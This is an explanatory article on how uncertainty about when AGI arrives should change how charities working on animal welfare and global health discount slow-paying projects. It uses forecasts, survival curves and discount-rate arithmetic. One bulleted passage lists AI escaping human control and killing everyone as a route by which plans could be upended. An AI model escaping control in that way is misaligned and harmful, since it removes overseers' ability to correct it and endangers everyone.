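# Planning horizons for non-AI causes when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

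## What is a planning horizon, and why would AGI shorten it?

A planning horizon is the date beyond which a planner ignores a project's effects or discounts them heavily. Charities, foundations and aid agencies all have one, whether or not they write it down, because money spent now can produce benefits for decades. In recent years some donors and charity workers have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a reason to bring that date closer, even for work unrelated to AI.

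Suppose a charity has money for one of two projects. The first pays for equipment that spares 100,000 animals a painful death this year, and then it ends. The second pays for research. It helps no animal for more than a decade, but from 2040 its findings spare 50,000 animals a year for twenty years, a million in all. (The figures are made up, to keep the sums easy.)

The two projects differ in their payoff profile, which is how a project's benefits are spread over the years after the money is spent. The equipment produces all its benefit in the first year, while the research produces none until 2040 and then a steady benefit for many years. A charity that counts all benefits up to 2060 will value the research ten times as highly as the equipment, but a charity with a planning horizon of 2035 will give the research no value.

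AI affects this choice through the disruption date, which is when AI has changed the world so much that a project's assumptions no longer hold. The research project assumes that in 2040 people will still farm animals roughly as they do now, and that companies or governments will still act on what researchers find. If those assumptions fail at some date and none of the benefit survives the failure, the options compare as follows.

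| Disruption at the start of | Animals helped by the equipment | Animals helped by the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2040 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2042 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2050 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2060 or later | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right, so an AI timeline here means a probability distribution over the date when AGI or some more drastic stage arrives, not a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this the central point of Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. A charity that planned only around the median would reject the research project, whose benefits start in 2040, even though Ord puts half of the probability after 2038.

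Ord gives his own example of a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's delay and the time readers take to find it. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within those five years, so he values a book at about 80% of what he otherwise would. Ord had in mind people who work on the risks of AI, but the same calculation applies to a health charity. A disruption that might come before a project pays off reduces the project's expected value, and the reduction is larger when the payoff is later.

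AGI could arrive months or years before the disruption date. Ord sets his threshold at what he calls transformative AI, meaning AI that has changed civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose that point because plans that mature after it are likely to go badly off course. The disruption date also varies from project to project. *Do Short AI Timelines Make Other Cause Areas Useless?* (Rethink Priorities, 2025) gives the example of research on how to build up health services in a poorer country. The research is probably useless if AI changes conditions there next year, but it may do a great deal of good if those changes take twenty years to arrive. The researchers at Rethink Priorities, which compares charitable causes, think the transition could well be slow and uneven.

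Why would AI upset a plan about farm animals or clinics at all? Rethink Priorities separates three routes, and doubts that any of them is as certain as people assume:

- AI that does what people want could solve the problem by itself. A charity that hands out bed nets has no further use once AI has helped to eradicate malaria.
- AI that escapes human control could kill everyone, or leave the world in a state where the old problems no longer matter.
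- AI could rearrange the economy, the law and politics so thoroughly that a plan drawn up beforehand no longer fits, whether the new world is better or worse.

The research project relieves no animal's suffering under either of the first two routes, even though one is a triumph and the other a catastrophe. The third route's effect is harder to estimate, because some of the project's benefit might survive or even grow.

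### Which causes count as non-AI

Most of the people who debate this belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists the movement's usual causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk and "meta" work, which means building up the movement itself. Global health and development and animal welfare, including wild animal welfare, are clearly non-AI causes. Climate is another, though it comes up less in these discussions.

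Pandemics and nuclear war are harder to classify. Their outcomes do not depend on AI alone, but AI may change how large the danger is. In the discussion under their article, the researchers at Rethink Priorities gave the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon. They consider this good but not great at present, because attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the ingredients becomes much more valuable. One reader concluded that funders might cut slow projects in poverty, animal welfare and climate, and hold nuclear and pandemic work steady. That is too crude as a rule for whole causes, since poverty, animal welfare and climate also include projects that produce results quickly, but it does show that an early AI transition can raise the value of non-AI work as well as lower it.

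Whether people in these fields should switch to working on AI is a separate question. A critic of the article argued that even if AI does not undercut work in these fields, work on AI might simply be more important, in which case it hardly matters whether a malaria project keeps its value. Rethink Priorities had deliberately set that comparison aside. A funder who believes AI is the most important cause in the world may still have a malaria budget to spend, and would still have to choose between a fast and a slow malaria project.

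### Three reasons to give later benefits less weight

Planners discounted the future long before anyone worried about AGI, and they had more than one reason for it.

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 2% a year, relief in 2040 counts for about three quarters as much as the same relief in 2026. This is a value judgement that does not depend on any forecast. Many philosophers argue that it should not apply to suffering, because pain in 2040 hurts as much as pain today.

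Ordinary risks are different, because they affect whether the benefit arrives at all. A research programme can lose its funder. A new government can repeal a law that a campaign spent ten years winning, or somebody may find a cheaper method first. Small risks add up over a long wait. If a project has a 5% chance of collapse each year, its chance of lasting the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040 is just under half. Some risks are larger. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, recalls that health and climate funders in 2023 and 2024 faced roughly even odds of a second Trump presidency and mostly did not plan for it. The new administration then dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and Congress undid much of the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law of 2022. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, uses the episode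 to show that funders can fail to plan for a shock even when it is foreseeable and ordinary.

Disruption by AI is the new reason to shorten a planning horizon. Like ordinary risks, it could prevent a project's benefit from ever arriving, but it could affect many more projects at once. A foundation with fifty slow projects can expect ordinary accidents to ruin only some of them. One AI transition could disrupt all fifty within the same few years, so spreading money across many slow projects gives little protection. We also can't estimate the odds from a track record, as we can for elections or charity failures.

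Rethink Priorities objects that even this is a difference of degree. A worldwide nuclear war would also leave very little of today's charitable work mattering, yet few people conclude that everyone should stop and work on preventing one. The two arguments do have the same form, but the difference in degree is large. The article itself cites Ord's earlier estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over a hundred years, which were about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, though he has since revised them slightly. Those estimates exclude the chance that AI upsets a plan in some milder way or by solving the problem it addresses.

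A planner who already uses a discount rate has to work out how much of the AI risk it includes. GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar, used a rate of 4% a year when the forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* appeared ("TAI" is transformative AI). Part of that rate was an allowance for uncertainty about the future. The post argues that this allowance should be larger than the AI risk alone, because other events could also upend the world, and concludes that GiveWell's figure was too low. A rate of 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of the deworming charities by 19%, and a rate of 7% would cut it by 45 to 46%, because much of the expected benefit of deworming comes from raising what children earn as adults. If GiveWell has considered the matter and expects AI to come late, the post asks only that it state and justify that view.

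### How the question arose

On 18 August 2022, freedomandutility (2022) posted *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The user pointed to the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, and asked whether people working on other causes took it into account, for example when deciding whether to give now or later.

A member of staff at the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, replied that AGI timelines did not matter in his daily work. He was speaking for himself and not for the foundation. His job was to make net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI did not yet help with that. He did keep a close eye on vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides, all of which he expected to affect the foundation's work. The answer makes more sense than it may seem to, because of the payoff profile of a net.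 As a reader of the Rethink Priorities article later observed, a net lasts only about three years, so AI would have to upset things within about four years to change the case for buying one. (The life that a net saves goes on for much longer, of course, and how to count those later years is a harder matter.)

Others in the 2022 thread agreed that people mostly ignored the issue but disagreed about whether they should. Rockwell Schwartz, who worked on building up the movement, thought people didn't use the forecasts partly because it was hard to know how. Tristan Cook had recently written about how timelines change the relative value of fast and slow projects, and later returned to the subject in a thread on whether donors should give sooner. A user called Sharmake defended the neglect, arguing that charities in other causes are a hedge against the possibility that AI does not transform the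 world, so they should plan for a boring, normal future.

The hedge argument works only for a charity that can do nothing useful if AI comes early. But the charity choosing between equipment and research can use the equipment to spare 100,000 animals a painful death this year, whatever happens in 2035. If it plans only for the normal future, it will always choose the research and never consider what it gives up if AI comes early.

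Minh Nguyen gave a better reason for caution in the same thread. He suggested that if the movement had existed in 1950, people worried about nuclear war would have dominated it for forty years, and research on other causes would have suffered. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point by citing Bertrand Russell, who wrongly predicted in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the world would see the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. One good outcome does not prove that the danger was small, but slow projects in 1950 did have decades ahead of them, and a planner who had ruled those decades out would have lost a great deal.

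The argument revived in 2025. In February, forum users were debating whether donors should hurry in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, and one thought they shouldn't, because savings might be worth far more after AGI. By the summer, Rethink Priorities had reported that people in non-AI work often voiced doubts about their own projects at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that some potential funders shared those doubts. Charities felt pressure either to show results within a couple of years or to design their work for a world with AGI.

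Animal advocates were especially active on this question. In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Hazo (2025) asked how soon each of the movement's main projects could help animals. A machine that stuns fish on a fishing boat can work as soon as someone installs it, whereas cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, was not being produced industrially anywhere. In August, Jamie Harris published *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* as a wake-up call. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity whose work would mostly help animals far in the future, published a first, openly tentative look at what transformative AI might mean for its field.

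Four years after the first thread, Conrad still found that grantmakers outside AI had not factored AGI into their plans, though he was only about 70% confident that some version of his thesis was true. A commenter found it strange that anyone could come to expect AI so soon and keep making grants in another field. Conrad agreed, and said he had written for people who were not going to switch fields.

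One reader of the Rethink Priorities article proposed a middle position, in which transformative AI reduces the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90% without making them useless. The researchers agreed that AI can substantially reduce the value of many projects, but they declined to replace one general discount with another because some projects become more valuable. If they are right, the effect of AI has to be estimated separately for each project.

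For the charity with its two proposals, that means solving three problems. It has to decide how to count the animals that the research would help after 2040, given that the disruption date is uncertain and some of the benefit might survive the disruption. It has to weigh a loss of 100,000 animals if AI comes early against a gain of 900,000 if AI comes late or never. It also has to find out which dates affect its choice. Disruption in 2030 and disruption in 2039 give the same comparison, so a forecast that distinguished them would not help it choose.

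## How likely is AI to upset a plan before a given year?

The charity choosing between equipment and research needs to know how likely AI is to upset its plans by 2030, by 2040 and so on. Forecasters express this as a survival probability, S(t), here the chance that the disruption date has not come by year t. If S(2040) is 60%, there is a 60% chance that in 2040, when the research is due to produce its first benefits, the world will still be roughly as the charity assumed.

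Nobody publishes the probability that AI will upset a plan for farm animals or clinics before a given year. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and they choose different levels. A planner has to turn their forecasts into a curve of probability by year, and then judge how long after the forecast event AI would affect a particular project.

### Forecasts as of November 2026

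Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. One of the milestones it tracks is the automated coder, which has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had changed its dates only slightly. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, then gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which left a 20% chance of waiting more than eight years.

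The forecast dates moved much further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo had put that chance at 23% in August.

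The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They extrapolated from this in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

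This is not settled. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, so outsiders mostly cannot check it. The article also reports that most people who fear an AI catastrophe think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

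Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. A charity's own forecast needs to include the chance of a slowdown, so its probability curve should be somewhat later than the project's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI under a demanding definition. The system must be available to buy and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform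 a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Forecasts from prediction markets and websites fall in between. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

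### Should a planner pick one of these forecasts?

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that almost everyone should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a wide range of dates. He gives two reasons, both about the people making the forecasts.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. A planner who settles on a few particular years has to believe that experts who expect other dates are very unlikely to be right, even though many of them work in fields the planner can't judge. Ord thinks that is too confident, because when two equally informed people disagree, each has the clearer view about half the time.

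Ord also points out that the experts are unsure of their own forecasts. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, but when Ord wrote his essay in early 2026, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave just a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. Ord found the same lopsided shape in forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Over the next few years, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier.

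There is some direct evidence for both reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. Each accounted for roughly half. A planner who asked a single expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert was perfectly honest about being unsure. (The finding covers all the panel's questions, so the split for the date of AGI could be different.)

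The November update also supports Ord. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. If METR's estimate is right, some of the field's most careful specialists had been much too confident about the next three months.

Ord's argument is weaker if some of the people who disagree have thought less carefully about the question than others. The AI Futures Project doubts that most AI experts have thought much about when AGI will arrive, and notes that their answers in the 2023 survey changed greatly with the wording of the question. Forecasters' track records also differ. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. It found that superforecasters and the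 general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic.

The institute's panel shows the same tendency. The institute asked its experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

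This is a reason to give the panel's dates less weight, but not to throw them out. A forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to master the hardest parts of every profession. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tests are misleading because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implies. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings could be correct.

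### Three reference curves

The calculations in later sections use fixed probabilities from three curves that cover most of the range of opinion. Each curve gives the chance that the forecast event has not happened by the start of a given year.

EARLY comes from Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord divides by American presidential terms. In it, the event has a 28% chance of coming before January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the term after that and 24% later. The chance that the event has not yet happened is therefore 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037.

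BROAD is Ord's own distribution: about 10% within three years, 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a hundred years.

LATE comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying each probability by the 80% chance that it does gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75).

| Start of | EARLY | BROAD | LATE |
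|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 2031 | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| 2033 | 37% | 70% | 89% |
| 2035 | 30% | 61% | 86% |
| 2037 | 24% | 53% | 83% |
| 2040 | 19% | 44% | 78% |
| 2050 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2060 | 7% | 23% | 46% |

The forecasters did not give a figure for every year, so many of these are estimates. Most of the estimates use a constant hazard rate between one known date and the next, where the hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet. After 2037 in EARLY and 2038 in BROAD, the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of years since 2026, because both distributions have long, thin tails. This choice matters for slow projects because a constant hazard rate after 2038 would put BROAD at 40% in 2050 instead of 30%.

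The curves also describe different events. EARLY covers AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, BROAD covers transformative AI, and LATE covers a majority of experts agreeing that a product on the market has passed a test. The difference between 44% and 78% in 2040 therefore comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from differences in what people were asked. Combining the panel's medians is also only approximate, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

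EARLY is no longer the earliest serious view. The November forecast of Lifland and colleagues implies a survival probability of 35 to 65% at the start of 2028, whereas EARLY falls to 65% in mid-2029 and to 35% in mid-2033. EARLY remains useful because it gives probabilities for a series of dates and does not depend on the METR report. Readers who find that report convincing can treat EARLY as a cautious version of their own view.

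Ord suggests that mixing several experts' distributions is a reasonable approach for a planner. Suppose a charity gives equal weight to the middle of the November range, to BROAD and to LATE. Their respective chances of the event coming before 2028 are 50%, about 7% and about 3%, which average to 20%. The November update makes a big difference to that average, but there is still an 80% chance that 2028 begins without the event.

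### How long after AGI would a project feel the effects?

The lag between AGI and the disruption date could be long for projects such as those involving village clinics or chicken farms. If a laboratory built AGI, a village clinic might not change that year. It would have the same nurses, unreliable medicine deliveries and patients walking in from the same distance. A chicken farmer would still have the same sheds and supermarket contracts.

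Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits and firms have to reorganise their work. Electricity took decades to transform factories, since owners got the full benefit only after they had redesigned their buildings and work around electric motors. On this view, AI could become extremely capable and still take decades to change most of the economy.

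The in-house data that Naam collected are consistent with this. OpenAI and Google have the best access to AI of any companies and employ people who know how to use it. If AI has trouble with messy work even there, it will probably have more trouble in a district health office with a weak internet connection. But the data describe the systems of 2026, and a planner wants to know about later systems, which may be far better.

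The case for a short lag is that superhuman AI, unlike electricity, might be able to do most of the planning, training and engineering that normally make adoption slow. As Zvi describes it, a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI, and would soon have systems that could do any intellectual work. Such systems could also speed up the production of chips and other hardware. AI Futures Project forecasters already allow for this, and Halstead thinks it makes a gap of more than five years between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts quite unlikely.

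Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Experts have not resolved this dispute. Because of the disagreement, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what would happen to society if AI progress sped up.

The lag also depends on how AI disrupts the project. Even if AI did the scientific work of eradicating malaria in an afternoon, it would take years to test a new vaccine or insecticide, manufacture it and deliver it to remote villages. An AI that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe even if no one in those villages had adopted any new technology. Political effects could also come quickly. If AI caused a budget crisis in a donor country, a clinic that depends on that country's aid could close long before any new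 technology reached it.

Disruption could come even before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, compared with earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture, as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it would rank even higher, with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Under LATE, which comes from the same panel, the chance of AGI by 2040 is only 22%. The 35% is an average and the 22% combines medians, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of the experts think AI could transform society without passing the panel's strict test for AGI.

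If the lag is fixed at three years, a project is disrupted by 2040 only if the AI event happens by 2037, so the planner reads the curve at 2037. With a lag of ten years, the planner reads it at 2030. In general, for a fixed lag of L years, the chance that a project is still undisturbed in year t is S(t − L). The table below gives that chance for the start of 2040, when the animal charity's research would begin to produce benefits.

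| Curve | No lag | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 19% | 24% | 60% |
| BROAD | 44% | 53% | 85% |
| LATE | 78% | 83% | 93% |

A three-year lag changes little, but a ten-year lag triples the figure for EARLY and brings it above the figure for BROAD with no lag. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo about AI and with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption should therefore be more hopeful about the research than someone who expects AGI later but thinks its effects will be immediate. How quickly clinics and farms change can matter as much to a charity as when AGI arrives.

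The lag should be shorter for BROAD than for the other two curves, because Ord's event already includes a doubling in the pace of technological progress. By the time it happens, the wider world has begun to change, so the lag only needs to cover the time the change takes to reach the project. Adding ten years to BROAD would make sense for a remote clinic but probably not for a campaign that depends on a national parliament.

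A planner who can't choose between the lags can average them. If lags of three and ten years seem equally likely whatever the date of AGI, the chance under BROAD that the research is still undisturbed at the start of 2040 is 69%, the average of 53% and 85%. This figure would be too high if the lag tends to be short when AGI comes early, for example because a sudden leap in AI research causes both.

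## How much expected impact does an uncertain end date remove?

The animal charity now needs to use a survival curve to estimate how many animals a project would help. We assume for now that all of a project's benefits stop at the disruption date, although in practice some may last longer.

Take a single year, 2045. If nothing has disrupted the research by then, it spares 50,000 animals that year. BROAD gives about a 35% chance that the old world lasts that long, so on average 2045 contributes 17,500 animals. The charity can do the same for every year and add up the results:

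Expected impact = the sum, over all years t, of b(t) × S(t)

Here b(t) is the benefit that the project would produce in year t without disruption, and S(t) is the survival probability for that year.

Adding up the research project's expected impact year by year gives the same answer as calculating its total for each possible disruption date and averaging those totals, weighted by probability, but takes less work. The 50,000 animals for 2045 are included in every total where the disruption comes after 2045, and the probabilities of those dates add up to S(2045), so both methods weight those animals by S(2045).

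If disruption follows the AI event immediately, the formula for the research project's full twenty years gives about 110,000 animals under EARLY, 310,000 under BROAD and 610,000 under LATE, out of a possible million. The EARLY figure is only slightly higher than the equipment's 100,000.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Under BROAD, the research has a 56% chance of helping no animals, because the disruption comes before 2040, and a 23% chance of helping the full million. A charity that uses the formula has to be risk-neutral, meaning it cares about the average number of animals it helps and accepts a high chance of helping none.

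### A constant hazard works like a discount rate

Economists face the same problem when they model saving for old age, because people do not know whether they will live to spend the money. Most of these models follow *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari 1965) and multiply the enjoyment of each future year by the chance of being alive in it. The model in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* has no other discounting, so the people in it would care about a distant year as much as this one if they were sure of reaching it.

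A project's lifetime ends at the disruption date. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) gives the example of someone with a 60% chance of receiving a delayed reward, who should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now. The probability that a project survives until a benefit arrives therefore works as a discount factor, the number that converts a future benefit into its value today.

The simplest survival curve has a constant hazard rate, h. If h is 10% a year, each year removes about a tenth of whatever chance of survival was left. Discounting at 10% a year removes about a tenth of the remaining value in the same way. In continuous time the survival probability is S(t) = exp(−ht), which is also the formula for discounting at the rate h. (A continuous hazard of 10% gives a 9.5% chance of disruption in the first year, because the chance of survival is already shrinking during that year.)

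Now suppose that a project gives 1 unit of benefit a year for 30 years. Its expected total is the area under the survival curve from now until year T, where T is 30:

(1 − exp(−hT)) / h

With a hazard of 10%, exp(−3) is about 0.05, so the total is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5 units. That is 32% of the 30 units the project would produce without disruption. With a hazard of 3%, exp(−0.9) is about 0.41 and the total is 19.8 units, or 66%.

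As T grows, the total approaches 1/h, the average wait until the disruption. At a hazard of 10%, that wait is ten years, so a project whose benefits would otherwise last forever has an expected total of 10 units. Making the 30-year project permanent would add only half a unit. At a hazard of 3%, the limit is 33 units, and making the project permanent would add more than 13.

Ordinary risks fit into the same formula because independent hazards add up. Suppose the project also has a 5% hazard of collapsing for reasons unrelated to AI. Its expected total is 15.5 units without the AI risk and 6.6 units with a further AI hazard of 10%. The project therefore keeps 42% of its expected benefit, compared with 32% for a project that had no other risks. The AI risk removes a smaller share from the fragile project because some of its later benefits would have been lost anyway.

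### Two rules of thumb

In 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI and know less about animal advocacy, spent two or three days on a question from the animal charity Anima International about how transformative AI should affect its field's work. They concluded that animal charities should heavily discount benefits that arrive late, and offered two simple ways to do it. A charity could discount benefits by 10% for each year of delay, or ignore any that arrive after ten years. They tried the first method on an existing estimate of Anima's work in Poland.

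For the project that gives 1 unit a year for 30 years, the penalty leaves 9.5 units (32%) and the cut-off leaves 10 (33%). The results are close because a constant hazard of 10% a year gives an average wait of ten years, and the cut-off assumes a wait of exactly ten years.

The agreement disappears when the benefits are spread unevenly. If the project gives nothing for ten years and then 1 unit a year until year 30, the penalty leaves 16% of the benefit and the cut-off leaves none. If a project gives all its benefit in the first ten years, the penalty leaves 63% and the cut-off leaves all of it. Small delays can also change the result greatly under the cut-off. A law that would free hens in year 9 counts in full, but it counts for nothing if parliament takes two years longer.

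The next table compares both rules with the three reference curves, again with no lag.

| | Share left of a steady benefit, years 0 to 30 | Share left of a late benefit, years 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10% a year | 32% | 16% |
| Cut-off at ten years | 33% | 0% |
| EARLY | 28% | 14% |
| BROAD | 51% | 36% |
| LATE | 75% | 67% |

The 10% penalty is close to EARLY, as one would expect, because Vaintrob and West expected little in the world to be the same by about 2035. A charity that finds Ord's distribution more convincing would undervalue its slow projects if it applied the 10% penalty, and would undervalue the late benefit by more than half. One reader of their advice, who favored a forecast of about twenty years until AI fully automates remote work, thought a 3% rate was fine. A constant hazard with a median wait of twenty years is about 3.5% a year.

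Vaintrob and West called the cut-off very simplistic and suggested that a charity could get a better rate by commissioning a forecast, but they felt fairly strongly that even a crude discount was better than none. For a charity that currently counts benefits decades ahead in full, they are right under any of the three curves, because a third of the late benefit disappears even under LATE, the latest of them.

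### Why an average hazard is too pessimistic

Nobody knows the true hazard. Suppose a planner thinks that 10% and 3% are equally likely. The 30-year project gives 9.5 units on average at 10% and 19.8 at 3%, so its expected value is the mean of those, 14.6 units. This is about 11% more than the 13.2 units the planner would get by putting the average rate, 6.5%, into the formula. That lower figure is wrong because 6.5% is not one of the rates the planner considers possible.

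The error grows with the delay. For a benefit fifty years away, using the average rate gives a survival probability of 4%, while averaging the two survival probabilities gives 11%.

The forum post *GiveWell misuses discount rates* argues that GiveWell's use of a single discount rate leads to the same problem. In GiveWell's model, the extra income from deworming a child begins after eight years and lasts for forty. At a discount rate of 4% a year, that income is worth about 15 times one year's extra income. If the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the multiple is either 23.8 or 10.0, which averages 16.9. Deworming then looks about 12% better, although the average rate is still 4%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, and it happens because a distant benefit gains more value when the rate falls by two points than it loses when the rate rises by two points.

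The same person wrote this post and the companion piece arguing that GiveWell should raise its discount rate because of AI. The companion piece's argument lowers the estimated value of deworming and the post's argument raises it, but the two are compatible. A charity can expect AI to reduce the value of a slow project and still overstate the reduction by using a single discount rate.

Uncertainty about the hazard also makes the effective rate fall over time. Imagine a thousand possible worlds, half with a hazard of 10% and half with a hazard of 3%. After twenty years without interference, about 68 of the first group and 274 of the second are still undisturbed. Someone who lives in an undisturbed world at that point should think there is an 80% chance that the hazard was 3% all along. The chance of disruption in the following year has changed too, although the hazard in each world is the same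 as ever:

| Years without disruption | Chance that the hazard is 3% | Effective hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 80% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 89% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 97% | 3.2% |

The planner can apply these falling rates today, because a benefit in year 50 will arrive only in a world that has lasted fifty years, and most of those worlds have the low hazard.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He considered projects such as limiting climate change, whose benefits may arrive centuries later, when nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He showed that a planner should average the possible discount factors, not the rates. This weights each possible rate by its probability times its discount factor, so high rates gradually count for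 less. In the very long run, only the lowest possible rate matters.

The lowest possible rate of disruption by AI might be zero, meaning that AI never transforms the world. If a planner gives that a 10% chance, S(t) never falls below 10%. For the longest projects, such as restoring a forest, that 10% chance may account for most of the expected benefit.

Weitzman's argument assumes that the project's payoff is unrelated to which rate turns out to be correct. But Vaintrob and West point out that AI might come late because a large nuclear war has set science back, and such a war would probably ruin animal charities as well. If some low-hazard worlds are bad for the project in other ways, the planner should reduce b(t) in those worlds before averaging. Uncertainty about the hazard would then add less value than in the table, though probably still some.

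### The broad curve at 5, 12 and 50 years

People in experiments discount short delays steeply and longer ones more gently. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this can be sensible for someone who does not know the hazard and lowers their estimate of it as they wait and nothing happens. He gave the possible hazards an exponential distribution, which makes lower values more likely than higher ones. If their average is k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), a curve with a much longer tail than exp(−ht).

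In the table below, Sozou's curve and the first constant hazard have the same twelve-year median as BROAD.

| Chance of no disruption by | Year 5 | Year 12 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROAD | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| Constant hazard of 5.8% | 75% | 50% | 6% |
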